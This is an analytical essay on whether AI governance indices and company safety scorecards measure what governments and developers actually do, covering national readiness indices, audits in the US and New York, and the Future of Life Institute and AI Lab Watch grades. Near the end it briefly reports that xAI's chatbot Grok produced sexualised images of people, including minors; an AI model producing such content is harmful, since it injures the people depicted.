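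Low correlations do not prove that any of the scores are inflated. A country can publish outstanding research but protect people's rights badly, so accurate indices of research and rights would score it differently. Levy Yeyati also points to differences in the countries covered, the age of the data and the sources. Disagreement between indices that try to measure the same thing is more troubling. Even on innovation and research, the average correlation across six indices was only 58%. But innovation scores mostly count patents, papers and investment, so policy documents are unlikely to explain that disagreement.

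Agreement between two indices also does not prove that they are right. Suppose each gives three-quarters of its weight to the same score for policy documents and one-quarter to a measure of its own. If the three measures have equal variance and are uncorrelated, the two indices would have a correlation of 0.9 even if the documents had nothing to do with what governments did.

Real indices share material. *Data Critique*, an analysis hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles, lists sources for the 2024 Oxford index. AGILE uses several of the same sources, including the World Bank's governance and government technology indicators, a global cybersecurity index and the UN's data on online government. These cover government in general rather than AI policy. AGILE and CAIDP overlap on paper commitments, since both take account of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

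Zhang and Khanam (2026), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, built an index entirely from the text of 72 policy documents in eight jurisdictions and found that it aligned with established benchmarks. Since an index based only on policy text can agree with a benchmark, agreement is not evidence that either one measures enforcement.

The correlation of 0.93 between the Oxford and IMF indices probably has a different cause, because few of the IMF's data depend on AI documents. Rich countries tend to have better networks, more graduates and more capable governments, which raise their scores on both indices. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, income per person and a marker for Latin America and the Caribbean together accounted for 39% of the variation in Oxford scores and 43% in IMF scores. The regional comparison in the same paper used Oxford's 2023 edition, so the correlation may not hold for the redesigned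 index.

### Do governments invest for the index?

Levy Yeyati argues that governments "invest for the index", putting money and effort into what rankings reward rather than what their citizens need. For this to be true, governments would have to care about their rank, act because of it, and neglect something more useful as a result.

There is good evidence that governments care about their rankings. Levy Yeyati reports that Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI set a goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI and the top ten in an index of open data. Iida and colleagues report that Ukraine launched a national strategy in November 2025 with the goal of joining the global top three by 2030.

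Governments also publicise their results. In December 2025, Kazakhstan's AI ministry announced that the country had risen from 76th to 60th in the Oxford index, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia in Government AI Readiness, Ranks 60th Globally*. In the same week, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation's *+14 spots in a year* (2025) celebrated a rise to 40th, and the Saudi state news agency publicised the country's first place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025). Egypt's communications minister, Amr Talaat, presented a 14-place rise as a success for the government's policies, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*.

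Some of these announcements soon went out of date. The January correction moved Kazakhstan up to 58th, Ukraine down to 41st and Egypt down to 52nd. The Philippines moved further. BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025) had reported a rise to 49th, but the corrected table put the country 43rd. That six-place change was almost as large as its reported progress over the whole year. Ukraine's ministry also boasted of a "record level" of digital government services, at 99.63%. In the corrected table, that is Estonia's score for Public Sector Adoption, while Ukraine's is 80.24. The ministry may have been quoting a narrower measure or simply a mistaken figure.

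It is much harder to show that a country's reforms caused its rise. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* attributes the country's rise to stronger policies, digital infrastructure and wider use of AI in public administration. It also reports that in 2025 Kazakhstan passed its first comprehensive AI law and turned its digital ministry into a ministry for AI and digital development. Those reforms may have earned points, but Oxford Insights changed its method in the same year. The 2024 edition averaged three equally weighted pillars, while the 2025 edition has six with unequal weights. China rose from 23rd to 8th and Spain from 31st to 13th. Jumps that large in a single year make it difficult to separate changes in a country from changes in the formula.

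The Kazakh reforms also do not show that the ranking changed policy. A government that wants an AI industry has its own reasons to pass a law and create a ministry, and it would welcome a better rank afterwards. The direction of causation is clearer when a government names a rank as its goal, as Saudi Arabia did. But whatever its motive, Saudi Arabia has done more than write a strategy, since the corrected Oxford table puts it 15th with 88.6 on Public Sector Adoption.

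Levy Yeyati's evidence for distorted priorities is thinner. The paper describes how the United Arab Emirates created high-profile AI ministries and recruited foreign talent, partly to rise in innovation rankings. A footnote mentions "anecdotal evidence" that several Latin American governments published strategies, often in English, to be visible in indices such as Oxford's, even when they had almost no budget to implement them. That would be a clear case of score inflation. However, the paper does not test whether governments would have acted differently without the rankings. A later version, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), makes the weaker claim that flaws in the indices "might incentivize" this behaviour.

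The incentive is still plausible, because governments chased places in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which ended after a scandal over manipulated data. Iida and colleagues invite governments to submit evidence for the next Oxford index. This should help countries whose work is hard to find from abroad, but it also favours governments that can spare staff to compile a submission.

Researchers could use the redesign of the Oxford index to test the claim. They could identify policies that began to earn points only in 2025 and check whether governments then adopted them faster than similar policies that earn no points. They would also need to track spending. If the number of new strategies grew while spending on them stayed flat, that would be much stronger evidence than a minister's press release.

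## Do governments carry out the AI policies they are scored on?

The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, published in July 2026, checks whether governments have AI policies and whether they act on them. It covers 135 countries, and a local expert in each gathered evidence for November 2023 to September 2025. Adams and colleagues use "framework" to mean any law, policy, strategy or set of guidelines.

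*Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance's summary of its index results, counts each country's framework on each topic as one case. Experts found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases where a framework was active. In the Global South, the index's group of mostly poorer countries, the share was 45%.

| Active frameworks | Share with evidence of implementation |
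|---|---|
| All countries and topics | 55% |
| Global South, all topics | 45% |
| Children's rights | 27 of 55 countries (49%) |
| Gender equality | 24 of 55 countries (44%) |
| Africa, labour and skills | 65.52% |
| Africa, ethics and sustainability | 20.45% |

The African figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. The smallest whole numbers that produce them are 19 of 29 cases for labour and 9 of 44 for ethics. If those are the real counts, one more labour case would add over three points. The 45-point gap is still too wide to be an accident of counting. The most likely explanation is that a ministry can carry out a skills policy by starting a course, while an ethics policy requires someone who examines AI systems and has the authority to object to them.

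A government may have acted even if the experts found no evidence of it, although experts who live in a country should miss less than coders working from abroad. The Global Center describes the index as a research and advocacy initiative, so it has some interest in finding a gap. But it also ranks governments that would prefer a higher figure, and its experts had to support their answers with evidence.

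### How much of the implementation was another document?

According to the Global Center on AI Governance, a government can put a commitment into operation through institutions, oversight mechanisms, programmes, standards, monitoring systems, budgets or consultations. Some of these are close to being documents, such as a standard or a budget that has not been spent. The 55% figure does not separate a working inspectorate from a published standard. Consultations cannot account for much of the figure, because those involving several groups outside government appear only 31 times in the whole implementation record.

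Adams and colleagues also award points for details in the framework, such as whether it allocates a budget and refers to outside consultation. These details make a policy more credible, but a coder can find them by reading the policy, so a careful drafter can earn the points before the government carries anything out.

Government work can count as implementation of a policy that did not cause it. An initiative counts as evidence of implementation if the government has a framework on the same topic, and as "government activity" if it does not. A training programme that began before the national strategy could therefore count as implementation once the cabinet approved the strategy. The 55% is best read as the share of policies that have some government work alongside them, whether or not the policy caused it.

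The first edition scored draft laws and policies as government actions, the category meant to capture implementation, so a bill could count as delivery. Adeleke and colleagues changed this for the second edition, where a public draft may count as a framework if there is evidence that it was still progressing, such as a consultation or a debate in parliament. Drafts fit better in this category, but including them affects both headline results. They raise the number of frameworks, and they lower the implementation rate because nobody can carry out a law that parliament has not passed. The average number of topics that Global South governments cover rose from 2.5 to 4.7 between the editions, and some of that growth comes from the new rule unless the researchers reclassified the older drafts.

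The first edition of the index gave a weight of 40% to government frameworks, 40% to government actions and 20% to the work of universities, companies and civil society, according to *Strengthening AI governance* (Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy, 2025). A government with perfect frameworks, no actions and no outside activity would start with 40 points out of 100. The index makers then multiplied each country's results by a coefficient based on measures such as the rule of law, control of corruption and government effectiveness. The coefficient could be as low as 0.25, which would cut the 40 points to 10.

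The coefficient roughly corrects for score inflation, since a law has less effect where courts and officials are weak. However, it measures government in general, so two countries with the same coefficient would have their scores cut by the same proportion even if one had carried out all of its AI policies and the other none. Kumar and colleagues add that the index did not directly assess whether the frameworks and actions protected anyone's rights.

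The second edition merges frameworks and actions into one pillar, AI Policy, alongside pillars for civil society and for enabling conditions. A country's overall score is therefore a weaker measure of delivery than the separate implementation rates. Nigeria, for example, ranks 38th in the world and first in Africa. According to *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*, by the Nigerian press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda, the index makers praise three of the country's frameworks (its 2025 AI strategy, its 2023 data protection law and a 2025 directive with extra safeguards for children's data) and one action, a government programme intended to train three million people in technical skills. The data protection law requires a parent's consent before anyone processes a child's data, but only a record of complaints and penalties would show whether companies ask for it.

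A separate African index supports the same conclusion. *Bridging the Gap*, by the Kenyan legal organisation Lawyers Hub, presents the Africa AI Governance Index 2026, for which 97 researchers scored all 54 African states on 80 indicators. Every sub-region scored highest on strategy and vision and lowest on implementation and impact. About 15 states had adopted a national AI framework and 24 more were drafting one, while protected budgets and independent oversight bodies were rare. Lawyers Hub concludes that African governance now needs "budgets and staff, not more documents". The low implementation scores could partly be due to harder questions. A few badly run states are unlikely to explain the pattern, since it appears in every sub-region.

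### Where countries have to show a record of action

A November 2026 assessment by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, requires more proof. It examines how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of the most capable AI. Researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge led the work, and AI companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Baidu contributed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) divides readiness into six dimensions, 22 indicators and 130 yes-or-no questions. Laws and institutions had to be in place by 31 August 2026, and records of action had to date from January 2024 or later.

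The assessors put each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S at the top to D. The top two tiers, S and A, count as "relatively stable arrangements". To reach a tier, a country has to meet a particular combination of conditions. The answers are not added up, so a country cannot make up for a missing condition by doing well on others. The assessors published no overall scores or ranks.

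Institutions were the strongest of the six dimensions. Technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability were weaker. The table shows the share of countries with stable arrangements on eight of the indicators, alongside the minimum required for tier A.

| Indicator | Share with stable arrangements | Least evidence that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds | National AI standards, membership of the international standards committee and a published plan |
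| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds | A body with the responsibility, an official risk report and an official warning |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half | A bill before the legislature and one regulatory meeting about a specific AI product |
| Disclosure and transparency | More than 40% | A disclosure law, official guidance and a company's signed safety commitment |
| Independent verification | More than 40% | A law requiring assessment before use and continued supervision afterwards |
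| Adversarial testing and evaluation | Fewer than 40% | Published tests of whole systems or agents, with either published attack tests or official rules and guidance |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter | A reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of an incident received or handled |
| Deployment controls | About a fifth | Rules for approving and suspending AI systems, and a record of a suspension or restriction |

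The World Internet Conference assessors state that adopting a rule is not the same as implementing it. They apply this distinction to individual questions, but the tiers do not always reflect it. A country can be rated "stable" for independent verification because its law requires checks, even if nobody has yet carried one out. The standard for incident reporting is stricter, and about six of the 24 countries had a reporting channel, a duty to report and at least one published case.

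Countries tended to do worse on the indicators that require a record of action. Laws, policies and ethical rules are a partial exception. More than half of the countries qualified there, even though a regulator must have taken some action. However, a single meeting with a company counts as action, and a bill that has not yet passed can count as the law.

Requiring a record of action can also understate a government's capacity. To reach tier A on deployment controls, a country must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A regulator with the power and staff to do this would still fail if it had never met a system bad enough to stop. Some of the low figures for deployment controls and incident reporting may therefore reflect a lack of occasions to act rather than a lack of ability.

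Part of a country's score for testing reflects work by companies. The assessors accept published test results from any domestic institution, and their listed sources include the safety documents that AI developers publish with their models. A country with a large AI company can therefore look better prepared even if its government could not repeat the tests. The 24 countries are also not typical, because the team chose them partly for how much public information was available. Thirteen are high-income, and only three are lower-middle- or low-income. The gaps are probably wider in the rest of the world.

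### Missed deadlines in Europe

The EU's AI Act offers a cleaner comparison than either index, because it required all 27 member governments to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025. Most missed the deadline. Denmark had passed the necessary law in May. Ireland published a list of fifteen authorities in September, about six weeks late. Germany's cabinet approved a draft law only in February 2026, and Austria was even later.

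Germany nevertheless ranks sixth in the world in the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers evidence up to the end of September 2025. The World Internet Conference assessors count directly applicable EU regulations as law in France, Germany and Italy. That is legally correct, and Germany has other capable regulators, including its data protection authorities. But a point for the AI Act in a national score does not show that the country had anyone in place to enforce it.

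In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Its stated reasons included missing technical standards and delays in appointing the national authorities meant to enforce those requirements.

### What auditors found in Washington

US federal agencies have been checked more thoroughly than most governments. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, a Stanford University study, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined whether agencies had carried out two executive orders and a statute from 2019 and 2020. They divided the three texts into 45 requirements and searched public records for proof that officials had met each one. They could confirm compliance with fewer than 40% of them.

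They also checked whether up to 220 agencies had published an inventory of their uses of AI, which one of the orders required. Nearly half had not, including some that were known to use machine learning. An inventory is also a document, but it is hard for an agency to write an honest one without finding out what its staff are doing.

Lawrence and colleagues could see only what agencies had made public, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, can question officials and request internal records. In December 2023 it reported on 23 large agencies, 20 of which had disclosed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. A larger share of agencies had inventories than in the Stanford study, though small agencies made up much of the Stanford sample. But 15 of the 20 inventories the GAO reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate data.

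A later audit, published by the GAO in September 2024, found that agencies had met all 13 of the requirements it examined from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The requirements covered management and staffing and were due by March 2024. They were mostly tasks for central offices, such as convening a council of AI officials or issuing guidance, and were easier than changing how a large department buys and uses software. Still, the result counts against any general claim that governments do not do what their AI policies require. Officials delivered on time when deadlines were short, specific offices were responsible and the White House was paying attention. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so some of what they delivered did not last long.

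### A law with few visible results in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, regulates software that employers use to screen job applicants and candidates for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias no more than a year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Most of the policies counted in national AI scores create no duty that an outsider could check as easily.

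For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law, is exempt or does not use such software, a problem the paper calls "null compliance".

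New York State's comptroller then audited the city agency responsible for enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The agency had received two complaints in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring software did not reach the right department.

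New York would score well on any index question about whether a binding rule existed, an agency had the power to enforce it and the law provided for penalties. It would even get some credit for activity, because the agency reviewed those 32 companies. The auditors found the failure only by repeating the agency's review.

### What safety institutes have to work with

Indices usually record whether a country has a national AI safety institute, but these institutes differ greatly in resources. Britain gave the task force that became its institute an initial £100 million in 2023. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Canada promised its own C$50 million over five years.

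The World Internet Conference assessors ask whether a safety institute exists and whether the government has set aside money for safety research, but none of their 130 questions covers the amount of money or the number of staff. They also ask for research output, which is harder to fake than a founding decree. Tier A for safety research requires a national body or programme, a published report since 2024, and either dedicated funding or an official method for assessing risk. Nearly half of the 24 countries qualified.

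Published tests of named models are stronger evidence of an institute's capacity, because producing them requires specialists and access to the models. In December 2025, Britain's institute summarised its work on more than 30 advanced AI systems, and in September 2025 its American counterpart published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Counting publications would still understate some institutes' work, because results about biological weapons or security flaws may be too sensitive to release, and companies that give access voluntarily may want a say in what is published.

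### Delay or neglect?

A defender of the scores could accept all of these findings and reply that governments just need time to carry out their policies. A regulator cannot hire inspectors until a law creates it, and a ministry needs an approved strategy before it can ask for money. Many of the policies are also new, since strategies are spreading fastest among the newcomers to AI policy that Stanford HAI identified. On this view, the commitments will lead to capacity, and an index that rewards them only gives governments credit a little early.

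The argument's arithmetic is correct. Suppose every country takes three years to carry out its policy. If ten countries adopt a policy each year for six years, 30 of the 60 policies are in operation at the end. If instead one country adopts a policy in the first year and the number of new adopters doubles each year, there are 63 policies after six years, but only the seven from the first three years are in operation. The implementation rate is 11% instead of 50%, even though each government still takes three years.

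If half of all governments carried out their AI policies immediately and the other half never did, a single survey could easily mistake that neglect for delay.

| | Every country takes three years | Half act at once, half never do |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented after six years of steady adoption | 50% | 50% |
| Implemented after six years of doubling adoption | 11% | About 50% |
| Implemented among policies at least three years old | 100% | About 50% |

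Only the last row distinguishes delay from neglect in both cases, and it requires knowing how old each policy is. The 55% from the Global Index on Responsible AI corresponds to the first two rows, so it could reflect governments that act slowly but steadily, a large group that will never act, or any mixture of the two.

The claim that law must come first is weaker. The Global Center on AI Governance found frameworks on AI literacy in 71 countries but some government activity on it in 106, so at least 35 governments were acting without a framework. On cultural and linguistic diversity, 52 countries had government initiatives and 47 had frameworks. Britain's safety institute tested models for years without a statute of its own. A government needs a law to fine a company or demand its records, but not to train officials, hire engineers or test a model that a developer has agreed to share. The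 lack of a law is a poor explanation when a government isn't doing those things either.

Delays also inflate scores. If a country earns points for a regulator that opens three years later, its score overstates its capacity for those three years, even if the government sincerely planned to open it.

To tell delay from neglect, researchers would need to follow the same policies over several years and record the dates of adoption, first spending, first hiring, and first decision or test. They would also have to record repeals, since a government that drops a bad policy is not neglecting it. If the share of policies in operation kept rising as they aged, that would suggest delay, whereas if it levelled off well below 100%, some governments had probably stopped trying.

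Few data of this kind exist. Researchers could start with the two editions of the Global Index on Responsible AI and check how many frameworks with no matching action in the first edition had one in the second. A change in method makes this comparison harder, because Adeleke and colleagues now allow up to three initiatives for each indicator where the first edition allowed one action, which gives coders more chances to find something. The Global Center's summary reports the growth in frameworks between the editions but only the current level of implementation. The World Internet Conference plans to repeat its assessment every year and records the title, date and web address of the evidence behind each answer. If it keeps the questions the same, later editions could show how long countries take to get from a rule to a first recorded action.

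The direct records are short, but they differ. Federal AI inventories in the United States seem to have been delayed, since most large agencies had one by the end of 2023, though many were poor. New York's hiring law looks more like a case of neglect. The enforcing agency already existed and had legal powers and two years to use them, yet auditors who repeated its checks found many more potential violations than it had found.

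Europe may eventually provide the best evidence. Member states must name authorities and tell the Commission every two years how much money and how many staff those authorities have, and whether that is enough. The appointments and the first reports were due on the same day in August 2025, and the next reports are due in August 2027. Together, the reports would show which governments were late and which had created an authority in name only. The Act requires the Commission to pass the reports to a board of national representatives, but that provision does not require it to publish them.

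## What can company safety scorecards observe?

AI companies largely decide what outsiders may see, so anyone who grades them has to start with the companies' own documents. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from research papers, news reports, benchmark results and system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. They also sent each company a survey.

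Seven outside experts then gave letter grades. Each expert graded only the domains they had expertise in, and decided how much each indicator within a domain counted. The institute averaged the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It used the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a C+ 2.3 and an F 0.

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
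|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
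| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The grades are lowest for Existential Safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They are highest for Information Sharing, the only domain in which no company failed.

### Commitments, disclosures, practices and results

The 37 indicators fall into four kinds. Commitment indicators cover policies and pledges, like those in the national indices discussed earlier. Disclosure indicators give a company credit for publishing information or answering questions. Practice indicators cover things a company has done, and measured-result indicators cover outcomes somebody has recorded. These last two kinds are both delivery indicators. The table sorts the indicators by the institute's own definitions.

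| Domain | Commitment | Disclosure | Practice | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance & Accountability | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **All indicators** | **10** | **8** | **14** | **5** |

Some indicators could go in two columns. The serious incidents indicator, counted here as disclosure, covers both promises to report and reports made. The military use indicator, counted here as practice, covers both a company's policies and its contracts.

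Commitments make up 27% of the indicators, but they would carry 34% of the weight in the overall score if the experts weighted every indicator in a domain equally. Disclosures would carry 17%, practices 40% and measured results 9%. Commitments' share of the weight is larger than their share of the indicators because the four indicators on safety frameworks make up a whole domain, which counts as much as the information sharing domain with its ten indicators.

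Several indicators are easy to satisfy. Companies get credit for signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A third indicator covers the Seoul commitments, though its definition refers to adhering to them as well as signing them. A fourth gives credit for answering the institute's survey. With equal weights, going from F to A on all four would add 0.27 points to a company's overall score, equal to the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

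Signatures also counted in a second domain, where the Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral got some credit for signing safety commitments despite having no published safety framework. One expert dismissed those commitments as "generic". The credit was small, since DeepSeek and Mistral still failed the domain, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

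Five of the nine companies answered the survey. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not. A company that does not answer loses credit for taking part and leaves gaps in the evidence on other indicators, such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. That is a reasonable argument for giving credit for answering, but the credit still measures cooperation with the scorer.

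The summary page of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also lists ways for companies to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". For Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, the first suggestion is to publish a full safety framework and governance structure. For Meta, it is to strengthen whistleblower protections and make the company's culture match its policy, which requires more than writing a document.

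Pledges may be a poor guide to Chinese companies in particular. According to the grading sheets, American developers often make voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers work under binding rules on matters such as content labels and security assessments before release. Chinese companies may therefore have less reason to write their own policies. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese law to account for this difference, but it found no binding national rule there that explicitly covers the most severe risks.

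### Tests that only the company has seen

The Risk Assessment domain is meant to cover "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". For biological and chemical risks, for example, the experts could read that Anthropic had nine biology and two chemistry specialists probe Claude Opus 4.7, and that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 on 350 unpublished virology questions. The same row of the sheet reads "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, and all three failed the domain. In practice, the experts largely gave no credit where a company had disclosed nothing.

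A requirement to report test results is much harder to satisfy on paper than a requirement to make a commitment, because an honest company has to run the tests first. But the evidence is still the company's own account. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. It left out spending on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it.

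An accurate report can also understate a model's ability. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes how Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of whether a model could do AI research. The company later recalculated the score for the same model, allowing several attempts at each task, and got about 0.72. Outsiders can rarely check such choices because companies don't disclose most of their elicitation, the methods they use to draw out a model's full ability.

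Outside testers could fill some of this gap, but the index found almost no independent review. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their external testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already described external reviews as "far from independent". For the summer edition, the institute added survey questions about testers' financial and governance ties to the companies.

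OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external tests related to its own use of a model. It said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. Only OpenAI drew criticism for this, although other developers may do the same without saying so. It still got the joint-highest grade in the domain, so its openness does not seem to have hurt its score much.

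No company had run a human uplift trial on the models in the index. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without AI. The experts could be fairly confident of this because a company that had run one would have good reason to mention it.

### Whistleblowing at Meta

Three of the four Governance indicators concern whistleblowing. The first two cover how much of its policy a company has made public and how good that policy is, so a company could satisfy both with documents alone. The third covers how the company has treated people who speak up.

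Meta supplied details of its policy, and the institute called the policy's quality scores "reasonable". The experts still marked Meta down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company, and had suppressed dissent in other ways. Its grade for the domain was D+. The experts found similar mismatches between policy and conduct at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud.

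The experts could see the mismatch because part of the evidence came from outside the company, through press reports and accounts of past disputes. They could also take it into account in their grades because they did not have to follow a fixed formula. A simple average of the three indicators would have given Meta's policy twice the weight of its conduct, letting two good documents outweigh a bad record. However, the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much weight each expert gave to conduct or how far the experts disagreed.

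Outside evidence is also uneven. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some experts found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. The lack of reports may mean that staff can speak freely, that nobody has dared to speak, or that no journalist has asked.

### A recalculation from the published grades

A rough test for score inflation is to compare the domains that depend most on documents with those that depend most on practice and results. The table's first average covers Safety Frameworks and Information Sharing, and its second covers Risk Assessment and Current Harms. For Anthropic, the first is (2.7 + 3.3) / 2 = 3.0, from grades of B- and B+, and the second is (2.3 + 2.7) / 2 = 2.5, from grades of C+ and B-.

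| Company | Frameworks and Information Sharing | Risk Assessment and Current Harms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI | 2.5 | 2.15 | 0.35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.35 | 2.15 | 0.2 |
| Meta | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

Six of the nine companies do better on the document-based pair than on the other pair, and none does worse. The order barely changes. Anthropic leads both columns, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow, and Meta comes fourth. xAI is the exception. It ranks fifth on documents, but on the other pair it falls behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and ties with DeepSeek. xAI has published a safety framework and some of the standing instructions it gives its models. But one expert found "gaping holes" in its risk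 assessments, and the company failed Current Harms after reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of people, including minors.

If these four domains made up the whole index, half of each difference would be score inflation as defined earlier, or 0.25 points for Anthropic and about 0.33 for xAI. A reader relying on the documents could still judge fairly well which company is ahead, but would overestimate how well a company is doing.

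Information Sharing, rather than Safety Frameworks, accounts for most of the difference. Across the nine companies, the average grade is 1.60 for Information Sharing, 1.28 for Current Harms, 1.23 for Safety Frameworks and 0.99 for Risk Assessment. The experts graded written frameworks about as strictly as current harms.

Rounding could account for some of the differences. The institute rounds down to the nearest letter, so Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. The document-based pair scores higher for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI wherever the exact scores fall within each letter's range. For Google DeepMind and Mistral, the difference could disappear or reverse.

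The other weaknesses are harder to correct. The experts may be stricter in some domains, so a gap could reflect their marking rather than the companies. The second pair also relies on disclosure, since a company that hides its tests fails Risk Assessment even if the tests are good. The pairs can also conceal large differences between the grades they combine. Z.ai's averages for the two pairs are equal, but one of them combines an F for Risk Assessment with a C- for Current Harms. About half of the Current Harms indicators are safety benchmarks, which may be open to inflation.

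Comparison with the previous year's grades suggests that companies' safety documents are improving faster than their record on current harms. For the seven companies in both the latest edition and the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the average grade for Safety Frameworks rose from 1.13 to 1.49, the largest rise in any domain, while the average for Current Harms fell from 1.80 to 1.40. Anthropic's framework grade rose from C to B-, even though one expert wrote that the company's retreat from an earlier pledge to pause had undermined such frameworks across the industry. Part of the fall in Current Harms is probably due to two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel's membership also changed.

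The panel's outlook may affect the overall level of the grades. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several of its experts share those concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because customers can then build their own safety controls. This objection has some merit for indicators about controls that the developer operates itself, but it does not explain the lack of a published safety framework, since any company can write one.

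### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch is a narrower scorecard run by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. It lists actions that AI companies could take to prevent a catastrophe and scores each company by percentage on how far it has taken them. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* presented the first version, and Stein-Perlman rebuilt it in May 2025. The copy of the table in Stein-Perlman (2025) covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek.

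| Category | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing and supporting safety research | 70% | 0% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 44% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 35% | 0% |
| Planning for dangerous AI | 26% | 0% |
| Preventing catastrophic misuse | 14% | 0% |
| Preparing for models that scheme against their developers | 8% | 2% |
| Protecting model weights and code | 5% | 0% |

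Companies score highest on work they normally publish, such as research papers and test reports, and lowest on defences, which they have good reasons to keep private. Secrecy only partly explains the low scores. The security standard requires companies to prepare to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, so a company with good ordinary security could still score close to zero.

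In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) said "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the site mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and that more cautious alternatives would convey less. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, which is a fair question because Stein-Perlman calls the weights and the scores on particular criteria "largely judgment calls". Readers can open each cell to see the evidence behind it, so those judgments are easier to challenge than the confidential grades of an expert panel.

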